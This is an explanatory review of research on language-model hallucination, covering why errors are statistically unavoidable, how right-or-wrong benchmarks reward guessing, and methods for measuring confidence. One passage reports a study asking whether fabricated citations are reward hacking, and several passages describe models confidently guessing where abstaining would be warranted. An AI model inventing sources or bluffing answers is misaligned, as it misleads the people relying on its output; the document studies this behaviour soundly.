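The theorem links writing to an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. In the sorting test, half the statements are valid and appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every model,

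error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the chance that the model writes an error, |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of erroneous ones. There are usually far more erroneous statements than valid ones, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text.

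The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. Each error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are valid statements that the model rates too low. If they make up a share p of the training text, they make up p/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model assigns a total probability of at least p − δ to statements below the cut-off. At most |V|/|E| of that goes to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them below the cut-off and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

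A simple example is a birthday that never appears in the training text, for which one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

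A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model gives all its probability to a phrase that never follows this question in the training text, so δ is 1 and the lower limit on errors falls below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the earlier preprint, therefore states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its example of a system that avoids them looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise abstains. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk of the same name that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

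Base models have a small δ because pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the difference between the total probability the model gives those statements and their true share, and δ is the size of that difference. If δ were large, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training would not have finished.

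Kalai and colleagues call δ a weak form of miscalibration, but it differs from a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A model that abstained on every birthday it had not learned could have a large δ and still report perfectly calibrated confidence in the answers it gave. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must hallucinate to report its confidence accurately.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors and that every statement is either valid or an error. The first assumption favours the model, since errors in the training text would probably lead to more errors in its output. A second version of the theorem covers answers to prompts. It assumes that the training text consists of dialogues whose prompts resemble those the model will later receive, which the authors concede is unrealistic.

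Errors should be most common where valid and invalid statements are hardest to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns, and current models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but models process text as tokens, which makes this harder. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counted correctly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so better reasoning can't supply a missing birthday.

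### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such facts a model is missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. If 20 of every 100 birthdays mentioned in a large sample belong to people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people who are not in the sample at all. The share of facts seen once thus estimates the share never seen. Let s be that share, N the number of training examples and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

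error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20%, |E| is 364 and N is a billion, the second and third terms subtract about half a percentage point each. A base model with δ near zero should therefore get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong, close to the paper's round figure of 20%. With a million examples, the third term would subtract almost 12 points.

The unavoidable errors concern facts the model never saw, and the facts it saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw. The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on training giving no information about an unseen birthday, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. On these questions the model's sorting is no better than chance, with a misclassification rate of 50%, and the first theorem doubles that to an error rate of about 100%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that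 memorises every fact it has seen and guesses on the rest. Its error rate is at most slightly above s, so no proof could raise the lower bound much.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the floor either. A model that imitates that text abstains on a question only as often as "I don't know" appears there as the answer, and guesses the rest of the time.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar minimum hallucination rate for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. They noted that this bound does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times. Titles of books and articles usually do appear many times, because authors, libraries and indexes all repeat them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these occur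 because a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. That may be right, but then the bound does not explain invented references, one of the most troublesome kinds of error.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the lower bound on hallucination using very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records containing, for example, an actor, a director and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the model produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records can be lower than the share of records seen once because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination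 by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, though the reduction was statistically significant in only six of eight configurations.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that produces statements from outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this.

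Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, since a calculator produces true statements that nobody has written before. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption would leave almost no room for scientific discovery. They assume that existing data make some unseen statements plausible. If half of these are true, a model that proposes them will make one discovery per hallucination on average. When they trained models on materials science and gene regulation, data with more once-seen facts led to more discoveries. The 20% figure is therefore a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, not a general error rate.

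### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked about birthdays it has not learned. But if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model maximizes its expected score by guessing, however low its confidence. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might earn 5 or 6.

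Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. o4-mini is better by accuracy, but if each error subtracted a point, it would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. With both models instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

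The main experiment used the same questions to test whether a developer would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. With this method, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; if not, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues ran this check on four models, first with the plain questions and then with the scoring rule written into each question, which they call an open rubric. Each table cell gives the result without the check and then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

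| | Accuracy, plain question | Errors, plain question | Score when the question states a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried (0, 1, 3 and 9 points).

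The result at zero penalty is weaker than it looks. Abstaining makes no sense there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, which might have raised accuracy on the plain questions too. At a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the question did not mention the penalty, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the check's benefit therefore came from counting errors against the model, whether or not the model was told about the penalty.

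Stating the rule changed how the models answered without the check. GPT-5's score at a 1-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the penalty increased, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The experiment shows which behaviour accuracy scores reward, but not how much those scores influence developers. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on these benchmarks, and argue that developers in effect optimise for them when they choose data and methods. This is plausible, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so other considerations must matter too.

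The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model may follow a rule written into an exam question but still guess when someone asks about a drug dose without saying how serious an error would be. Another limit the paper notes is that its three categories (right, wrong and abstained) leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

### What post-training does to confidence

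The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala reprint the diagrams and comment that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, as their theory suggests. They add that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration, so the diagrams fit the theory but don't really test it.

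A simpler explanation lies in the arithmetic of rewards. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule, so a base model does best to give A a probability of 0.6. Now let reinforcement learning pay 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model chooses A with probability a, its expected reward is

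0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a,

which is highest at a = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to choose A every time. Its probability for A rises towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect but doesn't reverse it. The same thing happens with human ratings if the raters consistently prefer one answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found this pattern in four families of small open models whose developers publish every stage of post-training. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed almost all of this increase, and the AUROC barely moved, so preference tuning had exaggerated the probabilities but preserved the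 information about which answers were doubtful.

Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, so it can score an invented answer above an admission of ignorance. However, the preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites studies in which training on human ratings reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Such training could plausibly reduce these falsehoods and still encourage guessing elsewhere, because raters can recognise a popular myth more easily than a false date of birth.

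Checking a reference takes effort, so a false one can easily impress a rater. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base ones. Naboulsi also built an artificial rater that judged citations only by surface features, without checking whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

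Naboulsi does not conclude that the reward caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply references when asked, even when it has none. A preregistered prediction also failed, since post-training did not raise fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. A firm answer would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

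Reasoning training comes closer to such an experiment, because its reward is explicit. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with the standard reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model kept giving wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles and almost never abstained, although the prompt allowed it to. Such training need not make the confidence a model reports when asked less accurate. On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy questions, for instance, reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others. A model trained with a right-or-wrong reward may therefore estimate its chances of being right fairly well but have no incentive to abstain when they are low.

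### Would different scoring change behaviour?

Kalai and colleagues recommend adding scoring rules to existing benchmarks. This could work most quickly if models followed the stated rule, but the evidence that they do is poor. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and tested them on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%, even when abstaining on everything would have scored better. In a separate study, four models tested on SimpleQA did respond to the penalty. The results may differ because models can detect a missing fact more easily than a faulty calculation, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

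Even when a model abstains more, the penalty may not be the reason. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave 12 versions of small models a rule with a 75% confidence threshold, and they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. It had little room to rise, but it also fell without the line, by 5.5 points. The models still barely took the threshold into account when researchers told them the probability that their answer was right. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did better, so the failure may be partly specific to small models.

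Changing the training reward has a much larger effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues deducted 1 to 5 points for each error during training, wrong answers to the logic puzzles fell from about 15% to below 2%. The models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and on 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything. In competition mathematics, a larger Qwen model trained with a penalty of 10 cut its errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstained on 34% of the problems. Each of these models learned one fixed level of caution. A single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it.

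These results support the claim that incentives matter, at least when they are part of the training reward. They give less reason to expect that adding a sentence to each test question would be enough. New scoring rules would probably work only if they led developers to train for the new scores, and it is still a prediction that developers would do so.

### Models that search the web

Many assistants now look up facts before they answer, and the theory covers only some of their errors. The floor for once-seen facts depends on the model having no information about the answer, so it no longer applies if a retrieved page gives the birthday. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts for this reason. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict a document it has been given, since a system could check the answer against the document and filter out mistakes.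 When a model misreads a page that contains the right answer, the error must have some other cause.

The argument about grading still applies because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find a clear answer. Such failures are common enough to matter. Naboulsi cites tests by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools fabricated information at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they query a case-law database before answering. Those figures don't distinguish failures where the search missed the right case from failures where the model misused it, and the grading argument applies only to the first kind.

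What was said earlier in a conversation can also affect whether a search model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence it classed as neutral and varied the claim that came before it. When the assistant had already stated the claim confidently, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often than with no earlier claim, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 6.7 points less often. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, but the user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain the rise. Only the earlier claim changed, so neither a missing fact nor a scoring rule explains why Gemma abstained less.

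## How can confidence be read from a model that is already trained?

Most people who rely on a language model cannot change its training, but they can try to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Methods for doing this differ mainly in the access they require. Some use the probabilities the model computes or the numbers inside its network, which outsiders can see in full only if the developer has released the model. Others, called black-box methods, use only the text the model writes.

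### Token probabilities

The source of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model already assigns to each token as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Some commercial services disclose enough for this. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) reports that for models such as GPT-4, researchers can get the probabilities of the chosen tokens and of the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

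*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends partly on the choice of wording, so it is not the probability that the sentence is true. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.1. It gives the right answer 90% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.5.

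An answer's probability also falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer 0.36. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.95 for both. But a single wrong token, such as a digit in a date, can make a sentence false, and one improbable token barely lowers the mean. If one of the 20 tokens had a probability of 0.3, the mean would still be 0.90.

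Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the model can answer with a letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* explains that this is why large models were well calibrated in that format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration worsened, even in their largest model. Good calibration among listed options therefore doesn't show that a model can judge each option on its own.

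Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they usually settle on an answer during their reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer may be close to a copy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability of the answer tokens in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. On three sets of factual questions, the model was right 26% of the time and this measure had an ECE of 0.695, which implies an average probability of around 95%.

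### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are generally too high or too low. A network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label or token. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before this step:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

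At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. A higher temperature moves them closer together, and a lower one moves them further apart. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label) on labelled examples that the network did not see in training. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

The model from the earlier worked example gave 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 45 were right, and 40 with 0.6 confidence, of which 24 were right. Suppose every question had two options. A confidence of 0.9 then corresponds to a difference of ln 9, or 2.20, between the two logits, and a confidence of 0.6 to a difference of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Dividing these differences by T gives new confidences and a new loss.

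| Temperature | Confidence on the 60 answers | Confidence on the 40 answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.662 |
| 1.5 | 0.812 | 0.567 | 0.615 |
| 1.94 | 0.756 | 0.552 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.534 | 0.618 |

The loss is lowest at about T = 1.94, where the ECE has fallen from 0.09 to 0.023. The ECE doesn't reach zero because the same T applies to every answer, so lowering the confidence of the other 60 answers also lowers that of the 40 that were already well calibrated.

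Temperature scaling never changes the chosen label, and so doesn't affect accuracy, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1, and 0.64, 0.23 and 0.14 at a temperature of 1.94.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a film-review classifier from 6.6% to 1.8% and that of a news classifier from 8.0% to 4.1%. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, on three tests. A related method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that, with two labels, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without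 the added number.

Every such correction needs labelled examples that resemble the questions the model will later be asked. Xi and colleagues used trivia questions to fit corrections to the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in its output. The best correction, isotonic regression, can change the scores in any way that never puts a lower original score above a higher one. It cut the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on new trivia questions, but left an ECE of 0.274 on the three other sets of factual questions. Rescaling also barely changes the AUROC.

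### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method that avoids the problem of wording. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", which the paper calls P(True). The reply to the second prompt is a single letter, however long the proposed answer is.

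*EpiCaR* (2026) uses a similar question with "yes" and "no", and corrects for probability that goes to other tokens:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.24, the confidence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. The method needs one extra short query and the probabilities of two tokens.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Results improved further when the model saw five of its own answers to a question before judging one of them, though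 the gain was smaller for code and word problems than for short answers.

One weakness is that the model judges its own answers. In the experiments, models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. This is plausible, since a model's own errors are statements to which it assigns a high probability. The main experiments also used base models from 2022, before reasoning models existed. None of the comparisons described below includes P(True), so they don't show how well it works on reasoning models.

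### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is the simplest method because it requires only a line in the prompt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model can give its answer and its confidence in a single response, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

In early work, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to say in words how confident it was in its arithmetic answers. Tian and colleagues (2023) studied prompting alone. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), they found that a chat model trained on human feedback can state confidence numbers that are better calibrated than its token probabilities. The same was true of the two reasoning models that Xi and colleagues tested. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.825, compared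 with 0.251 and 0.636 for the probability of its answer tokens. The stated confidence was also better on the three other sets of questions, but its ECE was still 0.542.

The form of the request matters considerably. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared four forms of request on three sets of open questions, using four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

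| What the model writes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning, an answer and a number | 0.235 | 0.72 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.210 | 0.75 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", with numbers that add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.77 |
| An answer with wording such as "I am not very sure", which researchers convert to a number | 0.254 | 0.70 |

Spreading probability over several candidate answers worked best, perhaps because it makes the model compare alternatives. If another answer gets 30%, the first can't get 95%. Converting words to numbers worked worst. Accuracy hardly differed between the four forms.

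What a stated confidence measures also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a number stated before the model reasons can only estimate its chance of solving the question, while one stated after the answer can apply to that particular answer.

Even then, the number may reflect something other than evidence. Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran (2026) in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If stated confidence measures willingness to answer, and the relation between willingness and accuracy changes from one kind of question to the next, that would explain why rescaling transfers so badly. Models also sometimes leave the number out. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Qwen3-14B gave a usable number in only 72% of its responses.

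### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer.

Agreement is easy to count when the answer is a number or a letter. With free text, a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, does this in three steps:

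1. The model answers the question several times.
2. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and decides whether one follows from the other. Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. A program calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If p_g is the share of answers in group g, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g.

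Suppose we sample ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Three are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", one is "The capital is Canberra", two are "Sydney", one is "It's Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". The ten answers include six different strings but only three different meanings.

| Meaning | Samples | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
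| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Counting strings instead of meanings would have given 1.70 and made the model look much less certain than it was. For ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting, which requires access to those probabilities.

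Entropy is calculated over all the sampled answers to a question, so in the example it is 0.90 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The share of samples in the answer's own group does distinguish them, since it is 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Melbourne". Entropy is also not a probability, so converting it to a percentage requires labelled examples to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are right.

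The method works best for detecting arbitrary guesses. A model that never learned someone's birthday is likely to give a different date each time it is asked. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) call such guesses confabulations and report that semantic uncertainty correlates strongly with them when the answers are short.

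The grouping can separate two correct answers. "Canberra, founded in 1913" implies "Canberra", but not the reverse, so a program that requires implication in both directions would put them in different groups. Li and Du add that the usual procedure builds the groups greedily, one answer at a time, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. Wang and Zhang explain that comparing answers by general similarity has the opposite weakness, because a true sentence and a false one can differ only in a date.

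### Classifiers trained on right and wrong answers

Of the methods so far, only rescaling needs to know which answers were right. Researchers can also use a collection of answers marked right or wrong to train a separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct.

One type, called a probe, reads the model's activations. For every token, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, which together represent the text so far. The probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the confidence is

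p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Xi and colleagues trained such probes on 10,000 trivia questions, using the model's activations just before it writes its final answer. The probes worked best on layers about 60% to 65% of the way through the network. A trained probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but using one requires access to the activations.

An earlier classifier from Kadavath and colleagues shows how much the training questions matter. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict its success rate from the question alone. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.606 on story completion and 0.624 on mathematical word problems. After training on three more tasks, including story completion, the classifier reached 0.853 on stories and 0.752 on word problems, which it still had not been trained on.

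The probes from 2026 generalized better to new questions, though these questions were closer to the original ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was 0.015 on trivia and 0.014, 0.078 and 0.075 on the three other sets of factual questions. On competition mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

The probe was much worse at comparing different answers to the same question. For questions that Qwen3-14B sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the AUROC within each question was only 0.650. Choosing the highest-confidence answer from many samples was about as accurate as a simple majority vote. The probe mostly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly. Similarly, in the simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that ignored the answer still scored fairly well.

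A classifier can also work from text alone. Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, in which a small separate model reads the question and the answer. The developers create its training targets by sorting the questions into clusters and calculating how often the main model is right in each. The method suits commercial models whose activations are private, but it still requires answers marked right or wrong.

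#### Predictors calibrated within subgroups

A low average error can hide large errors for particular groups, so some researchers require calibration within many overlapping groups at once, a requirement called multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, October 2026) uses groups based on both the topic of a question and how the model reasoned about it.

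Their procedure starts with any rough confidence score, for instance from a language model that acts as a judge. Another model reads the written reasoning and answers set questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Each answer defines a group, and so does each topic. A program then looks for the combination of group and confidence level with the most harmful error. If responses with score v in that group are right with frequency u, it replaces v with u for those responses. This lowers the Brier score on the calibration data by

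(share of all responses affected) × (v − u)².

The program repeats this until every group's error is small. The language model itself never changes.

The reasoning groups can reveal calibration errors that averages by topic hide. In computer security, for example, 87 answers had confidence between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic alone. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. In 34 of them, the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning. Only half of those 34 were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Confidence was therefore too high in the first group and too low in the second, and the two errors almost cancelled out in the average.

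Fedorova and colleagues tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B with four sets of questions, two on knowledge and two on trivia. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from each set.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Corrected without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
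| Corrected by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary correction, which needs no groups. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the score by a further 4.5% to 15.0%. That gain is worthwhile for a company that already has marked answers, but it requires a model to read every chain of reasoning, and outsiders can use the method only if the developer shows the reasoning. The written reasoning only has to correlate with the errors, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Like other trained predictors, the groups worked best on the kind of question used to fit them.

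### Which method works best?

The review by Abbasli and colleagues, first released in April 2025 and since updated, includes an experiment with seven methods, but not semantic entropy, P(True) or probes. The table gives some of the experiment's results on Natural Questions. For the last column, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a confidence between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to a number.

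| ECE | Probability of the answer | After temperature scaling | Confidence in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.437 | 0.186 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.328 | 0.239 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.539 | 0.016 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.365 |

No method is best in every case. Temperature scaling almost eliminated Qwen2.5's calibration error but more than doubled Llama's. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given the same prompt to state its confidence in words, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.073, but its AUROC was 0.500, meaning its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

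These figures deserve caution because the researchers counted an answer as right if its BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, passed a threshold of 0.3. GPT-4's average BLEU score on trivia was 0.721 with a plain prompt and 0.051 when the prompt asked for reasoning. Its knowledge can't have fallen that much. The longer responses probably overlapped less with the short reference answers, so many correct ones were marked wrong.

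Wang and Zhang avoided this problem by having another language model, GPT-5.1, mark the open answers. They compared 24 black-box methods. The table shows averages over the same four models and three sets of questions as before. SelfCheckGPT is a sampling method that measures how well the other samples support the answer given.

| | Samples | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 1 | 0.72 | 0.235 |
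| Probabilities over several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 0.78 | 0.151 |
| Probabilities over several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.086 |

The ECE for semantic entropy is only a rough guide, since the researchers first had to convert entropy into a confidence. Averaged over four models, asking once for probabilities over several candidates had about the same AUROC as semantic entropy with five samples. Semantic entropy was 0.4 to 2.9 points ahead on three of the models but 10 points behind on GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. One model isn't enough to conclude that semantic entropy suits reasoning models less well, especially as GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was much less informative in *When Words Fall Short*. But the results from before 2025 may not hold for newer models.

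Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best result in the table. Other methods that combine several signals also generally did well, though none was best in every setting. Sampling can worsen calibration when a model is already accurate. On questions about a short conversation, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.010. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because a few stray answers lowered the confidence too much.

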